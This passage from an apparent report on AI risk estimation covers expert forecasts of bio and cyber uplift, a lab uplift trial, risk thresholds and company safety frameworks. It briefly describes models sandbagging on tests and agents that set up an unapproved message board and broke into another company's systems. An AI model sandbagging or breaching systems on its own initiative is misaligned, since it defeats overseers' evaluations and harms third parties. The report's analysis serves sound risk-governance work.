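| The same, but with closed models protected against jailbreaks, and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The 0.3% is the chance of a human-caused epidemic, which can start with a laboratory accident as well as an attack. Marginal risk is the difference between two rows. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

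Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, three months before the study came out. Anyone who accepted the specialists' risk estimates should therefore have used 1.5% as soon as it was published.

But a later panel's estimate did not rise in that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a follow-up survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists, which the institute began planning in August 2025. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question now also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The comparison is rough because the two panels contained different people, but it suggests that forecasts which assume AI has gained a capability are a poor guide to what people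 will believe once it has.

### What MIT's panel meant by "catastrophic"

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives much higher figures. A panel of 272 experts assessed the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy. Assuming that organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more, on average, for 18 of the subdomains. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their average estimate stayed above 10% for five subdomains and above 5% for all 24. The full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes examples of the feedback that panel members received between rounds.

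For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's published scale covers ten kinds of harm, and an outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of them. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would $100 billion in financial losses, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Two risks that are both given a 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore involve very different kinds of harm.

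The money scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins, so an expert who expected $50 billion in losses had to choose a level that didn't fit.

The 18 figures can't be added to get an overall probability, because they total at least 180%. MIT's categories overlap, so one catastrophe can count under several of them. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance and all 18 happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 10%. If they were independent, it would be 85%. The survey has no data on which case is closer to the truth.

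Each figure, including the 10%, is an average of experts' estimates, not a frequency based on counted events. An average of 10% could come from ten experts who all answered 10%, or from nine who answered 1% and one who answered 91%. People who are unsure also tend to assign some probability to every category, which raises the average for the most extreme one.

MIT argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is probably right for a 10% estimate based on a model and data, but these averages aren't a sound basis for judging whether a risk is tolerable. They are more useful for choosing which risks to model first. Even the ranking should be read with care, because two of the top five, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, are risk factors, not harms.

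### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) asked a much narrower question in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They studied one step, creating and deploying malware, in a model of attacks on large companies. Professional forecasters had estimated that a criminal group without AI would succeed at this step 25% of the time.

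The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five, with solve times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, specialists assumed it was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve, then estimated the group's chance of success. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

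Experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in Cybench. A developer can then test a new model and use the result to estimate its chance of success. The published estimates averaged about 35% for a two-hour puzzle and 48% for a four-hour one, so interpolating gives roughly 42% for a model that can solve three-hour puzzles.

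Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Participants asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. One changed an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. For later studies, SaferAI specified that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

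The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. One participant instead lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% when the next puzzle took humans longer, because it seemed tedious rather than hard. The time a puzzle takes is only a rough measure of how useful the skill would be to a criminal.

When Murray and colleagues later asked nine specialists for estimates for their ransomware model, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than for probabilities. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The mapping is therefore least certain for the most capable models, the ones a developer is deciding whether to release.

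### What a laboratory trial can add

An uplift trial removes some of this guesswork. It gives one group of people access to AI and another group only their usual tools, then compares how many in each group succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

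Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Nobody told participants which methods or materials to use.

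Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. But models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the main comparison would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. After seeing how few had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

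An estimator can multiply a baseline by that ratio. In a hypothetical scenario, a lone novice has a 0.1% chance per year of building and releasing a virus that kills 100,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. AI affects only one step in the scenario, making the virus.

| Uplift at the virus-making step | Expected deaths per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end) | 74 | −26 |
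| 1.42 (estimate) | 142 | +42 |
| 2.62 (high end) | 262 | +162 |

If a developer's limit were 50 added deaths a year, the central estimate would be below it, but the high end would be more than three times the limit. Judging from the shape of the range, the true figure has a roughly 40% chance of being above the limit. The trial makes a tenfold uplift from those models very unlikely, though it doesn't settle the question.

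The ratio of 2.62 is easy to misuse. Applying it to the 55% of people who could grow cells without AI would give a success rate of 145%, and applying it separately to three laboratory tasks would multiply the total by 18. A scenario that treats the laboratory work as a single step should use Hong and colleagues' own estimate for completing the core sequence, which was a ratio of 1.32 with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

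Some scenarios need a yearly chance of an epidemic instead of a ratio. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a simple way to convert a ratio into a yearly chance, using historical cases and expert judgement. Its example starts with a trial in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. In Hong and colleagues' trial, about one fewer in every 100 participants succeeded with AI than without it, with a 95% range from roughly ten fewer to seven more, though the tasks did not fully test whether participants could make influenza.

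The trial also took place in mid-2025, when participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be in a real attack. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the models' filters were off. An estimator should list these differences and state whether each one raises or lowers the risk estimate, rather than assume they cancel out.

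### Experts who disagree by a factor of 200

In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the participants put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, those two probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Scoring participants' accuracy helped less than hoped. The researchers ranked them on 12 questions with known answers, the most important of which concerned the laboratory trial. The 15 most accurate participants had a median estimate of 0.18%, not far from the full panel's 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Participants who correctly estimated how many novices can assemble DNA did not necessarily know how many people want to start an epidemic.

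Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range of estimates narrowed. The trial results may explain these changes, but participants had also seen each other's forecasts, and people often move towards a group's view without learning anything new about the question.

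### Errors in both directions

The panel clearly underestimated AI progress on the virology test. Raising every expert estimate to correct for this would be a mistake, because forecasts in the same field overestimated how well the AI group would do in the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the group would complete the core tasks, more than five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, expected 40%. Superforecasters were closest, at 16%.

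People seem to have underestimated how quickly models would pass written tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner do laboratory work. Risk estimators should therefore ask separately how likely a model is to reach a certain score by a certain date and how much harm would follow if it did. Once a model reaches the score, they can drop the first estimate and keep the second. If they merge the two into one forecast, nobody can tell which part to correct.

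The same caution applies to the panel's newer forecasts. After seeing the results, the median participant expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The first figure is barely above the 6.6% who succeeded without AI. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median outbreak estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate with AI thus only about doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

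### When the test stops measuring

A benchmark can only distinguish between models that still fail some of its tasks, so SaferAI's method excludes saturated benchmarks, on which the best models already score close to the maximum. But a benchmark can saturate after the specialists have given their estimates. In the Cybench pilot, a model that can barely solve the five-and-a-half-hour puzzle would get the same probability as one that could do a month of expert work. Once a model reaches the top of the scale, the estimator should report the value as a lower bound and ask the specialists about a harder test.

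A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or hide its ability, which would lower the scores used to estimate every step of an attack. Suppose a hypothetical attack has three steps, each with a 30% chance of success based on test results, for an overall chance of 2.7%. If there is a 20% chance that the model is sandbagging and its true chance of success is 60% per step, or 21.6% overall, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 21.6%, or about 6.5%. This is more than twice the original estimate. Using the average of 36% for each step would give only 4.7%, because that treats the steps as independent.

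The 20% is itself a judgement that cannot be derived from a benchmark score. An uplift trial is somewhat less exposed to the problem, because weeks of questions from confused beginners look more like ordinary use than a set of puzzles does. A model could still deliberately give poor help, in which case the measured uplift would be low.

### Combining the sources

The most direct evidence should set the central value, and weaker evidence should mainly affect the range. Counts of events in the same setting, with known exposure, are the most direct, followed by trials in which people attempt the actual task, expert estimates tied to a test score, and unaided judgement. A direct source ranks lower when it no longer matches the case. For a much newer model, Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a starting point, and the estimator has to state how far to move from it and why.

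An estimate should count each piece of evidence only once. The follow-up panel's 0.2% estimate already reflects the laboratory trial, so multiplying it by the trial's 1.42 would count the trial again. Averaging several surveys whose participants had all read the same papers also counts the same evidence more than once.

How to handle disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If they reason alike and differ by a few points, a median with a range is enough. With very small probabilities, the choice of average matters more. Five experts who answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% have a median of 0.3% and a mean of about 1.3%, and most of the mean comes from the 5% answer. An estimator should publish all five answers. The mean suits someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, while the median is largely unaffected by how high the top answer is.

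If experts split because they hold different theories, the estimator should run the whole risk model once for each theory. Experts in the Cybench pilot split this way. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that real malware involves many messy, connected problems that puzzles leave out. Among the complete sets of estimates, the figures for the four-hour puzzle were 55%, 60% and 60% in the first group and 33% and 33% in the second.

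Applied to an invented scenario with a baseline loss of $10 million a year, the two theories give very different totals:

| Estimate used for the malware step | Success rate | Expected yearly loss | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 25% | $10.0 million | – |
| Puzzles say little about real malware | 33% | $13.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Puzzles say a lot about real malware | 58% | $23.3 million | $13.3 million |
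| Average of all five specialists | 48% | $19.3 million | $9.3 million |

Nobody on the panel believed the last row. SaferAI's simulation draws on one specialist at a time, so its spread of results keeps both views, but its average still falls between them. It is more informative to tell a decision-maker that AI adds about $3 million or about $13 million a year, depending on whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks.

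Researchers could resolve this disagreement by asking programmers with roughly the skills of a criminal group to build harmless test malware for an isolated network, using a model that solves four-hour puzzles. If the 25% baseline holds for these programmers, about 40 participants would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 33% from one of 58%.

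## Using the estimate in a threshold decision

An estimate that AI adds $3 million or $13 million a year in losses can help a developer decide whether to release a model only if someone compares it with a limit. The developer can estimate the risk of each new model and compare the result directly with a risk threshold. Or it can work out in advance how capable a model would have to be to exceed the limit, and use that as a capability threshold. It then only has to test each new model against that threshold.

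Koessler and colleagues found that most industries that use risk thresholds apply them directly. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. US nuclear regulators are an exception, because they use safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety measures. For frontier AI, Koessler and colleagues would use thresholds in both ways, but they wouldn't let an unreliable estimate determine the decision. Exceeding the threshold could instead oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto, or to run more tests with outside evaluators.

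Many industries set two limits on risk, as the UK's nuclear regulator does. When a risk falls between them, the operator typically has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a developer's limits for a billion-dollar cyberattack are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and it estimates the chance at 8 in 10,000. A filter that halves the risk would save an expected $400,000 a year. The developer would have to install the filter if it cost $200,000, but probably not if it cost $20 million.

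### From a limit to a benchmark score

The indirect route is to set the risk threshold, build a risk model, and then find the level of ability at which the modelled risk reaches the threshold. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A developer decides that its AI model may add at most a 0.1% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars in damage. In its risk model, criminals make 20 serious attempts a year with the AI model's help. Specialists estimate an attempt's chance of success if the AI model scores 30%, 50% or 70% on a hacking benchmark. Without AI, the attempts would have almost no chance of success, so the developer counts all of the risk as added by the AI model.

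| Benchmark score | Success chance per attempt | Yearly risk with 20 attempts | Upper estimate, five times as high | Yearly risk with 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 0.4% | 0.24% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2% | 1.2% |

With 20 attempts, the central estimate of the risk is within the limit at a score of 50% and four times the limit at 70%, so the capability threshold lies between these scores. If each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor, the risk reaches the limit at a score of about 53%. The midpoint of 60% would therefore be too high a threshold, because the risk there is 0.18%.

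The developer also has to decide how much of the uncertainty range must fall within the limit. If the upper estimate is five times the central one and must also fall within the limit, a score of 50% fails and a score of 30% only just passes. Uncertainty alone has lowered the capability threshold by more than 20 points. If better evidence reduced the upper estimate to two and a half times the central one, the threshold would rise to about 40%. A developer that wants to release more capable models therefore has a reason to pay for uplift trials and better incident data.

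If incident reports show that criminals make 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk triples at every score, and a model that scores 50% fails even on the central estimate. The capability threshold then falls from about 53% to about 37%, although the model and the benchmark have not changed. If the upper estimate also has to pass, even a model that scores 30% fails, because its upper estimate is three times the limit.

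Safeguards can bring a more capable model back within the limit. With 20 attempts, a model that scores 70% would pass on the central estimate if its safeguards stopped 75% of the attempts. With 60 attempts, the safeguards would have to stop about 92%. Both figures assume that criminals who are stopped don't find another way to get the same help. A capability threshold should come with a measured requirement for the safeguards, because a list of planned filters doesn't show what share of attempts they would stop.

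Developers need some warning before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If scores in the example rise by 3 points a month and the developer tests every three months, it would need to set the alert nine points below the 53% threshold, at about 44%.

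### Choosing the limit

Whoever sets a limit like the example's 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) first has to decide what it covers. A limit on one type of attack should be stricter than a limit on all types combined. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. In the cyber example, if the 0.1% limit covered four equally likely types of billion-dollar attack, the limit for each would be 0.025%. A score of 30% would still pass, but a score of 50% would not.

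The same problem arises between companies. If ten developers each add a 1-in-1,000 chance, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 100. A regulator can divide the total allowed risk among them, which no single company can do.

The scope of a threshold also depends on which harms count as caused by the model. Critics object that frontier AI, like electricity, has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences or hold the developer responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but see it as a reason to specify which effects count. At a minimum, a harm counts only if it would not have occurred without the model. A regulator might also limit the threshold to direct effects, so that a cyberattack counts but the loss of jobs to AI does not.

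A limit of 1 in 1,000 a year allows a chance of about 1% over ten years, so a limit set for a shorter period must be lower to be equally strict.

For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, it usually makes more sense to apply the limit to marginal risk than to total risk, but total risk can then keep rising while each release stays under the limit. Suppose a developer releases five models, and each adds 0.08% to the risk from the one before. Every release passes a limit of 0.1%, yet together they add 0.4%. Measuring every release against the risk at a fixed starting date avoids this problem.

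**Aversion to large accidents.** Some regulators consider one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident with ten deaths. The limit is 100 times stricter for 100 deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000 deaths. If the developer in the example applied the same rule to money, it would accept at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, while a limit based on expected loss alone would allow 1 in 10,000.

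This aversion also helps explain why the invented examples here and earlier in the report have different limits. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million a year, while the ransomware developer accepted $4 million. The ransomware losses would be spread over many firms that could each recover, whereas a billion-dollar attack might disable a service that millions of people depend on.

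A risk threshold can be based on the risks people already accept, on limits in other industries, or on weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied one another. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable limits ranging from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A company that borrowed a limit from other industries could therefore choose between precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

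Weighing costs and benefits is more principled but also difficult. Maritime regulators used revenue as the measure of benefit, estimated aviation's revenue per expected death, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would not include benefits such as scientific advances. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally set the limits, since the public bears the harm and companies have an interest in lenient limits.

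### Letting an event force a review

Recalculating a risk can take months, and a near miss may show that the risk model was wrong in ways that updating its numbers can't fix. The model in the cyber example includes only human attackers. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems on its own initiative, counting that as one more attempt would not correct the model, because it has no scenario for an attack that no human started. An event-based trigger deals with these problems by requiring a review or a pause as soon as a certain kind of event occurs, before anyone recalculates the risk.

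The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a mild version of this. Signatories must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss, involving their own or similar models, that is likely to indicate an unacceptable risk. The reassessment covers whether the framework suits the models the developer expects to build and use over the next year, and whether the developer has followed it.

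The phrase "or similar ones" is useful because a breach at one developer can also require its competitors to review their frameworks, so the burden doesn't fall only on the company that discloses it. But the duty applies only if the developer judges that the event probably indicates an unacceptable risk, and a trigger should make that judgement unnecessary. The rule also requires only a review, not a pause.

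A stricter rule might read as follows:

1. If an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside its test, the developer stops all runs of that type the same day.
2. Within five working days, someone outside the team that ran the test decides whether the risk model already included such an event.
3. If it did, the estimator updates the rate, and the runs resume if the result is still within the limit.
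4. If it didn't, the runs stay stopped until the modeller has added the scenario and someone has estimated its risk.

A rule of this kind could have helped before the Hugging Face breach. If unapproved communication between agents had been a trigger, the run would have stopped in late June, when staff found the agents' message board, two weeks before the break-in began. The right trigger is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and a developer that stopped for every odd event would get little done. Ten false alarms a year, at five days each, would take up 50 working days.

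The prospect of a pause also discourages reporting, so the design of the trigger affects how many reports come in. A trigger based on the number of reports would be the worst choice, because a developer could set it off just by training its staff to report more of what happens. A specific kind of event would be a better trigger, preferably one that network logs record automatically, so that the pause doesn't depend on an employee's willingness to report it.

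The pause should also be narrow. Stopping one type of test for a week is a small sacrifice for honest reporting, but stopping all training would give every manager a reason to classify the event as something else. The pause should be longer if outsiders discover an event that the developer knew about and hid. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company could give its own employees the same assurance.

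### What the EU Code asks developers to decide

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to use parts of both routes. They must model and estimate each systemic risk, then decide whether it is acceptable under criteria they have already written down and justified. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and assess the risk again. They must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the market.

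The criteria include risk tiers. For each tier, the developer describes in general terms which safeguards it would need. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A regulator can use it to see whether the safeguards are likely to be ready in time.

Developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. CSET notes that they have to define measurable tiers in advance, based on model capabilities, so they can't loosen their standards just before a release. However, they can set a lenient limit from the start. Because the tiers describe capabilities, a developer can also comply without stating what probability of harm each tier represents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the Code as an advance on current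 practice, in which developers typically compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the risk.

### The limits in three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian rules, comes closest to setting a risk threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. But its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability and rely instead on capability tiers, safety margins and "holistic judgment".

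The developer in the worked example would want to know how many attacks a year each of the three cyber tiers implies, but the tier descriptions don't include this. A Tier 2 model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

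OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the foundation of its approach, sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A billion-dollar cyberattack would be far below that. Anyone comparing OpenAI's risk estimates with a limit therefore has to check which document the limit comes from.

Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, plus lower "tracked" levels that it introduced in April 2026. A model below all of them counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google can still release it after deciding that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. That decision depends on how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, what other public models can do, and "the historical incidence and severity of related events". Near-miss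 data is thus a formal input to the decision, but the framework doesn't specify how many events would change it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

For misuse, these safeguard conditions apply only to external release, not to internal use or further development. That limit is reasonable when the threat is a criminal who needs access to the product. The conditions would not address an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, which Google would have to handle under its separate misalignment rules.

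Anthropic has moved away from a limit on its own risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on every developer, and that the world could become more dangerous if one pauses while others with weaker safeguards continue.

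The argument has some force, because a pause by one company may only move customers to a less careful one. But every other company can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. The argument also depends on an estimate of how much of the risk would remain if the company paused. In the worked example, a developer at 0.24% could claim that competitors would cause 0.2 percentage points of that risk anyway, which leaves 0.04%, well below the threshold. Someone should check the 0.2 figure as carefully as any other number in the risk model.

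In place of the old promise, Anthropic has to publish Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, and it aims to have outsiders review them. The policy's capability thresholds are mostly stated in words, such as AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use certain biological weapons. The clearest numerical threshold concerns research, and Anthropic will consider it met if AI progress reaches twice its usual speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

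### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Meta, 41% | xAI had 31%; the other ten had between 4% and 29% |
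| Defining how much risk is acceptable | Meta, 22% | OpenAI had 16% and xAI 13%; almost all the others were below 10% |

No company stated its limit as a combination of probability and severity or described how it had chosen its limit. None published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Most paid little attention to changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers, and ten of the 12 scored 10% or less on this. In the worked example, the change from 20 attempts to 60 is of this kind. None set a strict numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, like the 75% or 92% calculated earlier.

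The low scores partly reflect the choice of scoring criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which developed the quantitative method behind the ransomware model, and their criteria unsurprisingly reward risk modelling and explicit limits. They scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company gets credit for written promises it ignores but not for careful work it hasn't promised in writing. They also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

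The ratings also predate the newest policies. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. Still, readers can easily check that the policies set no probability limit, and OpenAI's newer rules for accepting risk don't set one either. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. For risk analysis, which includes setting limits, that company would still score only 39%.

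### What prompted OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and preliminary test results suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Neither is an estimate of the probability of harm.

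The evidence on Astra had come in less than two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities. This was the indirect route, in which a capability threshold is set in advance, and the result came too close to that threshold. OpenAI decided that being unable to rule out the capability was enough reason to act, much as the developer in the example might require the upper estimate to pass.

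So the threshold and the event each had an effect without a risk estimate, which supports the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But neither a breach nor a test score shows how long a pause should last or how good the new safeguards have to be. To decide either, OpenAI would need to estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

### Estimates bent to pass

A company with an incentive to produce a low estimate can get one through several small changes, each of which would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. In the worked example with 60 attempts, a model that scores 50% has a yearly risk of 0.24%. Suppose the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of four steps. Lowering each of these probabilities and the number of attempts by one-sixth reduces the risk to slightly under 0.1%, and the model passes.

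Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders with different backgrounds. Companies could also split a scenario among several groups. For a biological attack, separate groups would estimate the chances that attackers devise a workable plan, acquire the pathogen, grow it, prepare it and release it. Someone who sees only one step can't easily tell how low their estimate has to be to keep the total risk under the threshold. But each group needs to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, or the estimates will repeat the error of treating linked steps as independent.

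It also helps if the developer publishes the risk model before testing the new AI model. The developer then only has to look up the risk that corresponds to the score, and any later change to the risk model is visible. Signatories of the EU Code must record how and why they changed their frameworks, and the same rule would suit the numbers in a risk model. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

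On the indirect route, a developer may still be tempted to test a model half-heartedly so that it scores 49% instead of 55%. Outside testers with full access to the model are the best protection against this, and the developer shouldn't be free to choose only testers it expects to be lenient.

### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to the frameworks on more basic grounds in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, but the views are the authors' own. They reviewed five frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and concluded that the companies guard against dangers they have thought of and implicitly treat all others as negligible. They think mature industries instead assume that "we have probably missed something important".

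They also argue that the companies treat test results as an upper limit on what a model can do, when a test can only establish a lower limit. A framework should therefore include the chances of failing to anticipate, to detect, and to contain a dangerous capability. They found that none of the five had a process for estimating any probabilities.

This is an argument for more numbers, and the worked example can include some of them. With 20 attempts, a model that scores 50% has a yearly risk of 0.08%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test missed part of the model's ability and that it is as dangerous as one that scores 70%. The risk becomes 0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or about 0.11%, which is over the 0.1% limit. If the developer also reserves a fifth of the limit for scenarios it hasn't thought of, 0.08% is left for the known ones, and the model fails by a wider margin.

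Companies have since accepted part of the criticism. OpenAI now treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. But the reserve for unknown scenarios is still a guess in any framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for finding entirely new types of risk.

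Collman and colleagues would not be satisfied with a better cyber estimate, because they think that creating artificial superintelligence with current understanding would most likely end in disaster, and that honest estimates would show that continued development is reckless. The disagreement is over how much of the total risk lies in scenarios that analysts can list and count. For ransomware, that share is probably large, and a limit based on attempts and success rates is useful. For loss of control over systems far more capable than people, near misses with today's agents may be poor evidence of the outcome, and a developer that stays within every cyber limit would still have no good answer to that risk.

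They expect companies to object that critics would attack any number they published. They reply that inviting such attacks is the purpose of publishing it. A company that states a 0.1% limit and a 0.08% estimate gives its critics something specific to disprove.

### Whether capability thresholds are enough

A simpler view is that developers should set capability thresholds and test against them without estimating probabilities, since they can measure their own models far more accurately than the number of criminals. Thresholds are also quick to apply. OpenAI, for example, made its announcement the morning after it reached its conclusion about Astra.

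Someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. A developer that sets it at a score of 53% without a risk model has no reason to lower it when attempts rise from 20 a year to 60, although the risk at that score triples. The developer has still judged how much risk is acceptable, but nobody can see how much.

A capability threshold therefore still needs a risk estimate. A developer could publish the number of attempts it assumed when setting the threshold and the number at which it would recalculate. In the example, a model that scores 50% reaches the limit at 25 attempts a year, so the developer shouldn't wait for reports of 60 attempts before recalculating.
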